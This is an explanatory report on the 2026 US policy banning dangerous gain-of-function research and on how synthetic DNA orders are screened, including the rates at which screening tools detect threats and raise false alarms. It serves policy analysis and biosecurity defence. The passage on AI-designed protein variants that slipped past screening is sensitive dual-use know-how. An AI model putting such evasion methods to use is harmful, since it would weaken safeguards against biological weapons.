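Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called the new policy the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The 2014 pause had stopped funding temporarily, and under the 2017 framework a panel could approve even the riskiest project if the benefits justified it. Wain-Hobson reads the new ban as covering the H5N1 ferret experiments and any repeat of the work that recreated the 1918 influenza virus. The ban does not cover purely computational research unless an entity of concern takes part, but a White House group will monitor work that combines biology with AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring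 AI dangers*, 2026).

The ban on entities of concern depends instead on where the work happens and who does it, and it covers all of the life sciences. Once officials list a country, an American agency may not fund even a harmless study of rice yields there. The ban does not cover work inside the United States by a foreign scientist, even one whom officials have listed. If officials list China, the two governments could still discuss biosafety standards, as the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had recommended, but American agencies could no longer fund joint research there that might test those standards.

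### One proposal, from application to audit

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants to know why a virus of farm animals occasionally infects people. She plans four experiments with a partner laboratory abroad and thinks one of them might change which hosts the virus can infect.

Before applying, the researcher must state in writing whether any part of her project falls, or might fall, under the ban. She concludes that three experiments fall outside it and that the fourth is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. She and her university's review committee write a first analysis of risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no stake in the project. A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate.

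The researcher must also name the main participants, including any foreign ones. If her foreign partner's laboratory is in a country of concern, the agency cannot fund that work. If it is in another foreign country, the agency must check that the laboratory's safety and security rules meet American standards, consulting the State Department where appropriate.

The agency compares her statement with the proposal and can reclassify any experiment she has misjudged. If the agency is still interested, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must explain how she will control access to the laboratory, protect her data, handle publication and change the fourth experiment so that it cannot turn into banned research.

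All of this goes to a single national review board. Federal agencies set up the board, and its members include government officials as well as outside experts, though the policy calls it an independent third party. It must include biologists, doctors and people who know law enforcement, cybersecurity and ethics. The intelligence agencies can send it information. The board should respond within 90 days "to the extent practicable", so the applicant has no guarantee of an answer by then. In a declared health or farming emergency, or where the work is critical to national security, officials can request a review within 30 days.

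The board makes a recommendation and the agency decides. If the board concludes that the fourth experiment is banned research, she has to drop or redesign it. If the board is satisfied, the agency can make the award on condition that she follows the plan, and her university's committee checks at least once a year that she does.

If the virus behaves unexpectedly once the work begins and the experiment may now meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. When she submits her results, she must also describe the precautions she took, if the journal asks.

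A researcher who decides at the start that none of her experiments raises a concern signs a negative attestation and skips the national board. To discourage false or careless attestations, the board may audit up to 25 per cent of them each year, but it is not required to audit any. The policy provides no budget for audits. The NIH alone receives tens of thousands of applications a year, and few universities are likely to have prepared for audits at close to the maximum rate.

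### Penalties, and who escapes them

A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The same sanctions apply to a scientist who fails to report that her work has unexpectedly become dangerous because she didn't recognize it. Agencies may also treat one researcher's violation as her employer's.

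Grant agreements must also state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay. This statement exposes grantees to the False Claims Act, under which a court can make anyone who knowingly obtains federal money on false terms repay several times the loss. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) advises universities to count this among their risks. The risk of such damages makes this condition much closer to binding law than most funding conditions.

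The policy still leaves a gap for privately funded research. A university that takes federal life-science funds must look for risky research on its premises that others pay for and report it every year, but the policy does not forbid that research. A company with no federal funding has no duties under the policy. The policy encourages such companies to adopt similar procedures and warns that refusing may count against them if they later seek federal grants or contracts. A footnote acknowledges that stopping the research everywhere would take an act of Congress.

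### What agencies have issued so far

Accounts of the deadlines differ because the policy sets two for agency guidance. One passage gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to write guidance suited to their own missions. Another gives them 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions, and sets the same date for the lists of entities of concern. The national review board was due within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. NIH's notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), mentions only the 120-day and 90-day deadlines, as do many summaries, including *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026). Universities have until January 2027 to set up their committees and begin annual training.

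The agencies appear to be late. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the expected start of the policy. On 24 November, a week after the 120-day deadline, Harvard Medical School still had the policy under future changes in *Immediate*, its running list of rule changes for researchers, and advised them to keep watching for guidance. The list already included an NIH notice of 13 November on another subject, so it was probably not just out of date. There was also no public sign by then of the entity lists or of the board's members.

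The delay most affects scientists whose work the NIH has already flagged. Their projects stay on hold until both the guidance and the board exist, and some have been paused since mid-2025. The virologist's fourth experiment would be put on hold too.

Universities are also preparing for new rules on accidents. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes to replace the genetic-engineering guidelines the agency introduced nearly fifty years ago. The draft would extend the work of university biosafety committees to all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk experiments. The comment period closed on 19 October.

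### What oversight costs

The best-known attempt to measure how restrictions burden research is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010). It compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the select-agent rules following the anthrax letters. After the change, more people published more papers and more institutions worked together, although many scientists had predicted a collapse. However, each paper took roughly two to five times as much grant money as before. Researchers also left the field faster than those who studied *Klebsiella*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover.

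Regulation probably explains only part of that rise. Federal biodefence spending grew very quickly in those years, and some of it paid for buildings and for newcomers who had not yet published. The select-agent rules also require background checks and inventories, which are not part of a grant proposal review. The study is therefore evidence that strict control can make research much more expensive without stopping it, but its multiple cannot be used to predict the effect of the 2026 policy.

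Nobody has a comparable figure for the funding rules. The suspended projects have lost more than a year, and every university that takes federal life-science money will have to check all its biology projects, most of which pose no unusual danger. Society may also lose vaccines and treatments, depending on how useful the banned research would have been. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed agreed that such research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. The experts split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments.

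The benefit of oversight is just as hard to measure, because the accidents it prevents can't be counted. The virologist Felicia Goodrum told PolitiFact that much gain-of-function work carries very little risk and that institutions and funders already reviewed it carefully. The panel's record of four projects is consistent with both her view and the opposite view that reviewers were looking at too little.

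### The microbiologists' objection

The American Society for Microbiology supports oversight of pathogen research in principle but objected to this policy the day after its release. ASM (2026) argued that the definitions are broad, the line between dangerous and "potential" research is ambiguous, and the penalties are high. The society expects the policy to result in a ban on "swaths of research" that the country needs to prepare for outbreaks. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) made a similar point about preparedness.

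The administration has not published a direct reply, but its statements contradict the society's prediction. The day before the objection, HHS said that the policy preserves the development of vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests, and that focusing on consequences works better than using a limited list of pathogens. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from ASPR, the department's preparedness office, also says the policy is "not intended to impede" basic or applied research.

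The society is right that the policy is ambiguous. Research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome loses its funding, while research that "could potentially result" in one goes to the board. An outcome is potential when experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but the policy never defines a substantial risk, so two competent committees could classify the same experiment differently. The exception for medicines is also unclear. A footnote instructs reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm to society, but according to the opening paragraph, some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance".

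The society's prediction about the effects is less certain, because they depend largely on guidance that agencies have yet to write. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, as saying the outcome could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher and thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research generally.

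The rules are likely to discourage some legitimate research, even if nobody intends it. A university that wrongly clears a project could lose its federal life-science funding for five years, whereas flagging a harmless project mostly just delays the scientist. Cautious administrators will therefore send the board too many projects. The old panel received four projects in seven years, and the new board could easily receive many times that number while trying to respond to each within 90 days.

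## How does screening of DNA orders work, and how well?

Companies that sell synthetic DNA face a sorting problem much like the new federal review board's, but with far more cases and far less time than the board's 90 days for each. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report by an American engineering biology consortium, notes that customers in many countries can receive a short piece of DNA within 24 hours and a gene-length piece in about a week. The checks have to fit into that time, and they also have to be cheap, because a gene-length order typically costs only $70 to $210, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio.

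### One order, from checkout to archive

Suppose a university vaccine laboratory orders a 1,500-letter gene from a virus on the federal select-agent list. The supplier asks for a name, institution, address, telephone number and email, and uses software to confirm what it can, such as whether the shipping address belongs to the university. EBRC recommends these identity checks for every order. It also recommends asking customers whether they are knowingly buying a sequence of concern, which is a stretch of DNA or RNA that screening must flag because it is linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

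Software then compares the gene with a reference set. Under federal guidance from 2023, which the Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, it examines every stretch of 200 letters, including overlapping ones. Cells read DNA three letters at a time to make proteins, and a reading can begin at any of three positions on either strand, so the software also translates the order in all six ways and compares the results with known proteins. Under a rule called "best match", it flags the order if the closest match to any stretch is a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless the identical stretch also occurs in an unregulated organism.

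Many customers regard their sequences as trade secrets, so SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares encrypted orders with an encrypted reference set. Epstein and colleagues explain that the encryption also prevents anyone from extracting a list of dangerous sequences from the reference set.

The software flags the vaccine laboratory's gene, and the order goes to a human expert. Under the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's protocol, the expert can accept the order, accept it subject to further checks on the customer, or reject it. Because the gene does come from a listed virus, the supplier needs to know whether the laboratory has a good reason to want it. Staff look up the researcher's publications and employer, consult sanctions lists and ask about the intended use. They would worry if the stated purpose didn't fit the customer's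 job, or if the customer asked for unusual secrecy.

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) found that by 2025 national and international guidance had converged on a tiered approach, in which suppliers verify every customer's identity but verify legitimacy and purpose only when an order contains a sequence of concern. The guidance is less clear about how much evidence is enough. A professor with a long publication record can easily show a legitimate purpose, but a new company with an equally good reason for its order may have little evidence of it. American guidance from 2010 suggested that such customers supply references.

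If the answers are satisfactory, the supplier makes the gene and ships it. Otherwise it should decline the order, and it can report a suspicious customer to the FBI, or to the Commerce Department if it suspects an illegal export. Epstein and colleagues note that companies find reporting difficult because customers trust them with valuable intellectual property. A 2024 federal framework required the supplier to keep its records for at least three years, while the consortium requires eight. The longer period is based on the time limit for prosecuting someone who possesses a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

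### Why a match does not prove danger

Best-match screening measures resemblance, and many harmless sequences resemble dangerous ones. In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (2026), Alexanian, Beal and colleagues point out that even in the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, most genes have little or nothing to do with the threat. Harmless relatives often carry near-copies of those genes. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (2025), Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues tested six screening tools and found that just over half of the false alarms came from one harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which has close relatives that cause disease.

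Best-match screening can also miss hazards. A harmful gene may come from an organism that no government has listed, or someone may design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence.

Screening by function would mean checking what a sequence does, for example whether it makes a toxin or helps a microbe resist the immune system. A supplier could then clear a routine gene from a listed pathogen and reject a harmful gene from an unlisted one. But in 2010 the National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. The evidence biologists do have is also inconsistent. Godbold and Scholz observe in *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern* (2024) that researchers have used "virulence factor" even for genes that a microbe just needs to stay alive in its host. In the test by Laird and colleagues, one tool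 cleared such a gene, which the testers had labelled a concern.

A gene's effect also depends on the organism that receives it. EBRC therefore sees screening by function as a step towards a more ambitious system that would account for the cell and its environment as well as the sequence.

### How wide should the set be?

American policy on which sequences to flag has changed several times. The 2010 guidance covered any sequence unique to a regulated organism. The 2023 guidance kept that rule and urged suppliers to add harmful sequences from unregulated organisms as soon as practical. A draft federal framework of April 2024 again covered everything unique to a regulated agent, but the final version five months later covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

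Supporters of screening for a wide set of sequences argue that biologists have not tested most genes, so a lack of proof that a gene is harmful is only weak evidence that it is safe. Godbold, Kappell and colleagues (2022), in *Categorizing Sequences of Concern by Function*, reported thousands of microbial sequences that could reasonably be expected to make another microbe more harmful. Experiments have not confirmed most of these effects, but the team thought it irresponsible to assume the sequences were harmless.

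Supporters of screening for a narrow set of sequences argue that a poorly understood gene is hard to misuse, and that each extra flag takes time reviewers could spend on a known hazard. There is also a legal argument. In 2010, officials limited their list to regulated agents partly because it seemed illogical to restrict a piece of an organism's DNA when no rule restricted the organism itself. That argument is weaker for engineered DNA, since a gene from an unregulated microbe may do more harm in a different one.

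Suppliers have had to decide many cases themselves, and the vague definitions make this risky. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026) warns that a company may break the rules if it flags too few orders and lose customers if it flags too many. A shared database would help, but participants in EBRC's workshops disagreed about who should control and pay for it, and how many people should be able to see it.

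Alexanian and colleagues measured how often screening tools disagree by running about 1.1 million sequences through four of them. The combined results gave a clear verdict, either to flag the sequence or to pass it, for 80.5 per cent of the sequences, and conflicted for 4.4 per cent. For most of the rest, too little was known to decide. Among sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, the share with a clear verdict fell to 52.8 per cent. The four developers could share a mistake, so agreement does not guarantee that a verdict is correct, but the conflicts show where companies would treat the same order differently. An industry and research consortium then wrote common rules that settled 44.3 per cent of the conflicts over regulated viruses, but left most of the work on bacteria and fungi for later.

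### Ten harmful orders in a million

A made-up example shows why the number of false alarms matters so much. Suppose suppliers receive 1,000,000 orders, 10 of them from people who intend harm. Screening flags 95 per cent of the harmful orders and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful orders | Harmless orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged, on average | 9.5 | about 10,000 | about 10,010 |
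| Passed, on average | 0.5 | about 989,990 | about 989,990 |

The screening is useful because it cuts the number of orders to review from a million to about ten thousand while missing, on average, half of one harmful order. But only about one flagged order in a thousand is harmful, and Laird and colleagues warn that so many false alarms can tire reviewers and lead them to miss a real threat.

Checking flagged customers costs little. IFP cites a study that put the cost per customer at $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. For 10,000 flags, that comes to about $140,000 with a human reviewer, or 14 cents for each of the million orders. With AI assistance, it is about $12,000, or one cent per order. These sums exclude the cost of having an expert examine the sequence. If each flagged order is also delayed by three days, another invented figure, innocent customers wait a total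 of about 30,000 days. These delays would fall mostly on laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, including those that develop vaccines.

Raising detection from 95 to 99 per cent would catch, on average, 0.4 more harmful orders and leave the workload almost unchanged. Cutting false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the flags to about 1,000, of which about one in 106 would be a harmful order. Adding thousands of uncertain sequences to the reference set would increase the number of flags and reduce the share that are harmful orders.

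Suppose the check on the customer then stops 90 per cent of the harmful orders that reach it and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. The supplier would refuse about 109 orders, of which eight or nine would be harmful. Together, the two stages would stop 85.5 per cent of harmful orders, less than the 95 per cent flagged by the software, because reviewers would release some of the harmful orders it flagged.

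Flags are also harder to interpret in practice than the example suggests. The software correctly flagged the vaccine laboratory's gene, even though the order was harmless. Laird and colleagues say that flagged sequences typically make up less than 5 per cent of orders, a share that includes many such correct flags. Nobody knows how many orders are harmful. IFP knows of no case in which someone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the example's rate of ten in a million may be far too high. If one order in a million were harmful, only about one flag in 10,500 would mark a harmful order.

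### What tests have found

Until recently, researchers had few ways to compare screening tools. *Workshop Report* (Beal, Carter and colleagues, 2022) found that developers had no shared test materials or methods. Since then, some researchers have tested the software by feeding it sequences directly, and others have placed orders to see whether suppliers would fill them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*) examined proteins designed with AI.

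| Test | What researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laird and colleagues | Six tools, 999 DNA fragments | Each tool detected 95.2 to 99.8 per cent of the sequences of concern |
| Wittmann and colleagues, before the repair | Screening systems, with four companies taking part; more than 75,000 AI-designed variants | The systems missed thousands |
| Wittmann and colleagues, after the repair | Updated systems | About 97 per cent of the most dangerous variants detected |
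| Supplier test described by Epstein and colleagues | 38 companies | 36 supplied the material |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement standards, organized the test reported by Laird and colleagues. Half of the fragments came from genes linked to disease in regulated pathogens, and half from harmless bacteria and from viruses that infect bacteria. NIST removed the labels, sent the fragments to four tool developers and ran two other tools itself. The developers helped write the paper, but they did not know the answers when they ran the test, and NIST scored the results.

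One tool missed 4.8 per cent of the sequences of concern and wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the harmless ones. Another missed only 0.2 per cent but wrongly flagged 3.3 per cent, which would mean about 33,000 false alarms per million harmless orders. A third kept both error rates to 0.2 per cent, so better detection does not always require more false alarms. But NIST deliberately chose clear cases, and the lower agreement on the 1.1 million sequences suggests that tools do worse on the full range of sequences in regulated pathogens.

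Based on these results, NIST proposed that suppliers should pass if they detect 95 per cent of the sequences of concern and classify 75 per cent of all sequences correctly. The second threshold is lenient. In a test with 200 fragments of concern and 200 harmless ones, a supplier could pass while flagging 90 of the harmless ones. No company could afford to investigate 45 per cent of its ordinary orders, so NIST can probably rely on commercial pressure to limit false alarms and concentrate on missed threats.

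NIST plans to issue new test sets every month and have international non-profit organizations run blinded tests for suppliers. Testing only the tools would not be enough, because two suppliers can run the same tool with different settings. NIST has also drafted a guide to the evidence a company can collect before declaring that it meets federal standards. Even so, Beal and Alexanian wrote in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025) that there was still no agreed way to verify that a supplier screens effectively.

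### AI-designed proteins and the repair

The *Science* study tested whether screening could recognize a hazardous protein after AI software had redesigned it. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that a Microsoft-led team generated more than 75,000 variants and that existing systems did not catch them consistently. According to Microsoft's summary, thousands went undetected. The researchers then worked with the industry to update the reference databases and adjust the screening software. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, reports that the updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

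The variants were computer predictions, and the researchers did not make the hazardous proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3 per cent would have worked as toxins. IFP adds that redesigned versions of a few benign proteins did not reliably keep their function when researchers made them. However, the AI tools in the study dated from about 2023. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it will be a significant challenge to predict which entirely new proteins might be dangerous, and updating a database of known threats would not solve that problem.

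### From software to suppliers

Even good screening software helps only if suppliers use it and act on its flags, so the test in which 36 of 38 companies supplied the material is more worrying than the missed AI designs. The meaning of that result is disputed, and the industry has published a reply. A company that shipped the material may still have screened the order, if its staff saw the flag, checked the customer and decided that the purpose was legitimate. Testers need to know how each company handled the order to tell whether it failed to screen.

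EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a 2024–2025 project to examine the whole screening process, including customer checks and follow-up. IFP's authors collaborated on one such study and reviewed evidence from two others. They say the results confirm that screening is inadequate across the industry. None of the three studies is public, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion. The authors' organization funds work on screening, which gives them unusual access to the evidence but also an interest in the field.

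### How much of the market screens?

Estimates of the market differ because they count different things. IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, of which 33 per cent are in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) puts the American share of the world market at 55 per cent. Both figures could be right if American companies are larger than average. The biosecurity organization IBBIS, as cited by Longterm Wiki, counts more than 700 companies in 81 countries, but it includes resellers and makers of benchtop machines.

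None of these figures shows how many companies screen. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening, had 34 members in 2024. Even if all of them made gene-length DNA, they would be only about 17 per cent of IFP's 200 companies. Their share of sales could be much larger, and some companies outside the consortium also screen. But even if companies that screen made most of the sales, a person with bad intentions could still order from any small supplier that did no checks.

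IFP wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of companies screened, each of those stopped 90 per cent of harmful orders, and a buyer chose a company at random, a single attempt to order a harmful sequence would fail 72 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent of companies screened, it would fail 18 per cent of the time. In this simple calculation, each additional company that screens lowers the buyer's chance of success by the same amount.

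In IFP's own model, by contrast, increasing coverage from 10 to 20 per cent has almost no effect, and the benefits rise quickly only above 50 or 60 per cent. The model also includes repeated attempts, the chance that fear of detection deters someone, and the chance that a supplier's report leads to an arrest. The last two are very hard to estimate. IFP describes 80 per cent coverage as a target, not a threshold at which risk suddenly falls.

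The model also assumes that a buyer cannot easily tell which companies screen. IFP therefore opposes public lists of suppliers that do, since a list would also indicate which suppliers may not. But EBRC considers a public list critical, because universities need to know which suppliers meet the conditions of their federal grants.

Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update from Sentinel Bio, that screening all gene-length orders would not be enough. They want screening to cover shorter pieces of DNA and benchtop machines as well. IFP estimates that up to five times as many companies make short pieces as make gene-length DNA, and a short piece gives the software less sequence to analyze.

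Cost discourages companies from screening orders voluntarily. The Center for Health Security (2025) reports that many American suppliers screen, but that some in the United States and many abroad do not because they want to save money. A supplier that screens pays for something its competitors can skip, while the public gets most of the benefit. IFP concludes that voluntary screening will not cover enough of the market and that governments need to make screening mandatory.

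## Who in the United States must screen DNA orders?

No federal law requires American companies to screen DNA orders. A company needs the government's permission to make the genomes of certain listed viruses, or the genes for certain toxins, because the select-agent rules treat that DNA like the pathogen or toxin itself. For other DNA, the government relied for years on advice and then turned to conditions on research grants. Under a White House policy of 5 November 2026, federally funded scientists will have to buy their DNA from certified suppliers that screen orders, but people who spend private money may still use any supplier.

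### The industry writes the first rules

DNA suppliers wrote the first common standards themselves. Seven of them formed a consortium in 2006 and worked with the FBI on how to report suspicious orders, but the group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Five German firms then drafted a code of conduct under which a human expert would examine any order that software matched to a dangerous sequence. Epstein and colleagues recount that this review was expensive and that DNA prices were falling.

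In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt in Germany and DNA2.0 in the United States, proposed a cheaper screening method. Software would compare each order with a preselected list of sequences, without expert review. Critics objected that this would catch less than the checks many firms already made, and by September the two companies had withdrawn the idea. In November they and three other firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept review by a human expert. No regulator took part in that decision, and no rule prohibited the cheaper method.

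The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance eight days after the consortium's launch. The draft applied only to double-stranded DNA of at least 200 letters, a limit that commenters called arbitrary. The final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (October 2010), dropped the limit and advised suppliers to screen all double-stranded DNA. HHS left out oligonucleotides, which it considered less risky and harder to screen.

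The guidance had no legal force, but a 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that suppliers widely followed it. The review also noted that federal grant holders made up a very large share of American customers. Requiring grant holders to buy only from suppliers that screen would therefore give companies a strong reason to comply. The government's advisory board had recommended such a rule in 2006.

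Officials began to reconsider the guidance in 2018, after Canadian scientists reported making horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The effort lapsed, resumed in 2020 and produced HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). The new guidance was still voluntary but, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also included recommendations for customers, third-party vendors and the makers of benchtop synthesizers.

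### From advice to a grant condition

The federal screening requirement came out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence, which covered AI's use in biology. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) followed from the order the next April. Anyone who took federal money for life-science research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers declared their own compliance and, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains, could choose their own screening software.

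The framework had two stages, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to check every stretch of 200 letters against lists of regulated agents. From 13 October 2026, they were to check every stretch of 50, look for harmful sequences from unlisted organisms, and consider whether short pieces could be combined into something dangerous.

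Neither stage went as planned. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which left the framework's status uncertain. On 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, he signed the order on biological research that also led to the ban on dangerous gain-of-function work. The order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and was also meant to extend screening to research without federal funding.

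The replacement came fifteen months late, and in the meantime suppliers could not be sure which rules applied to them. Epstein and colleagues write that the May order countermanded the screening requirement. Yet Eurofins Genomics warned its customers in *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* that the rules for oligonucleotides would tighten in October 2026 as planned. On 2 October, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the second stage was eleven days away and the government had still not issued the promised guidance. The White House published the new policy 23 days after the second stage was due to begin.

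### What the 2026 policy requires

The new rules are called the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. The most detailed account of them is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that wants Congress to go further.

Suppose the university vaccine laboratory from the earlier example orders another viral gene in late 2027, when the policy is fully in force. The laboratory must order from a certified company, which the policy calls an "Adherent Supplier". For every order of 50 letters or more, the supplier must verify the customer and run the order through a screening tool that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. If the tool flags the gene, the tool's operator reports the flag directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier investigates, reports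 any concern it cannot resolve, and keeps its records for at least eight years.

If operators do report every flag, nearly all the reports will concern harmless orders, so the reporting procedures that NIST has been told to write will matter a great deal.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science money | The same |
| How a supplier qualifies | Declares its own compliance | Obtains certification and uses a NIST-verified tool |
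| Length checked | 200 letters, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 letters |
| Benchtop machines | Rules for their sale | The machine must also refuse unscreened jobs |
| Minimum time to keep records | Three years | Eight years |

The new policy's change for benchtop synthesizers may matter most, since no supplier sees what a laboratory makes on its own machine. The policy requires new machines, but not existing ones, to block any job that a verified screening tool has not authorized, though it allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. 王 (2026) notes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by *Science*, that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that the many machines already in laboratories remain open to misuse.

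The penalties are much the same as those for banned gain-of-function research, including up to five years without federal money and possible liability under the False Claims Act.

NIST must write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and verify the screening tools before October 2027. It must also test both tools and suppliers by trying to evade their screening, which would partly provide the independent verification that screening has lacked. But the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the money would arrive in time.

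### Orders outside the policy

The policy controls suppliers only through their federally funded customers. A company, private laboratory or individual without federal funding can buy from a supplier that has never applied for certification. NTI interprets the policy as not requiring even a supplier that serves both federally funded and other customers to screen orders from the latter. The text says agencies should apply the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability" to all orders, but it provides no means of enforcing that.

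An estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. That figure understates the security problem, because someone who wants to do harm can avoid using federal money. The policy would stop such a person only if suppliers extended their checks to everyone. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the policy a commendable start and hopes suppliers will do this, but he finds some of its terms vague and questions its 50-letter cutoff.

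### Why a supplier might ask for regulation

The added cost of screening may keep suppliers from extending their checks, which is why some people want a law to require it. Ash and Birch, two hypothetical suppliers, each spend $90 to make a gene and want to earn $10 on it. Ash also spends an average of $6 an order on screening, so it charges $106 while Birch charges $100.

Suppose 4,000 of Ash's orders move to Birch because of the price. Ash then earns $60,000 a year and Birch earns $140,000. If Ash kept screening but cut its price to $100, it would keep its customers but earn only $4 an order, or $40,000 a year. If it stopped screening, it could charge $100 and earn $100,000. Screening at the lower price is the safest of these options for the public and the least profitable for Ash.

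Now suppose that 12,000 of the 20,000 orders come from federal grant holders, who must use a supplier that screens, and that private customers divide between the two firms as before.

| Rule | Ash, which screens | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 orders, $60,000 | 14,000 orders, $140,000, no screening |
| Grant holders must buy from a screening supplier | 14,400 orders, $144,000 | 5,600 orders, $56,000, no screening |
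| Every supplier must screen | 10,000 orders, $100,000 | 10,000 orders, $100,000, with screening |

The grant condition shifts the disadvantage from Ash to Birch. Birch has a good reason to get certified, since it could then recover its lost business, but a supplier that never sold to grant holders would lose nothing by not getting certified. Birch could also screen only its orders from grant holders and keep selling to private customers at $100. Only the third rule removes the price difference on every order. Under that rule, Ash and Birch earn the same profits as if neither had screened, and their customers pay the extra $120,000 a year.

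The disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper. If making the gene cost $20 instead of $90, Birch would charge $30 and Ash $36, so Ash's price would be 20 per cent higher than Birch's instead of 6 per cent. Gronvall told KPBS (2019), a California public broadcaster, that the price of genes keeps falling while each near-match still takes up a highly paid employee's time. She favoured a condition on federal grants because it would turn screening from a burden into a business advantage.

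Real suppliers have some reasons to screen that the example leaves out, such as the liability and bad publicity that would follow a sale to a terrorist. Even so, according to NTI, the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip the safeguards. Large suppliers have publicly asked for binding rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists Twist and Ginkgo among the companies that have endorsed screening bills.

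### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress proposed screening laws in 2023 and 2024, but none passed. Mehta and Hopkins describe the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, as the first bipartisan bill to require the private sector to screen DNA orders. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026.

The bill would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen their orders and customers. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, this requirement would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and would include audits and tests that imitate an attacker. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* says the bill would also have NIST set up a "sandbox" for trying out biosecurity tools, and have the executive branch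 review its scattered biosecurity powers and begin to fill the gaps.

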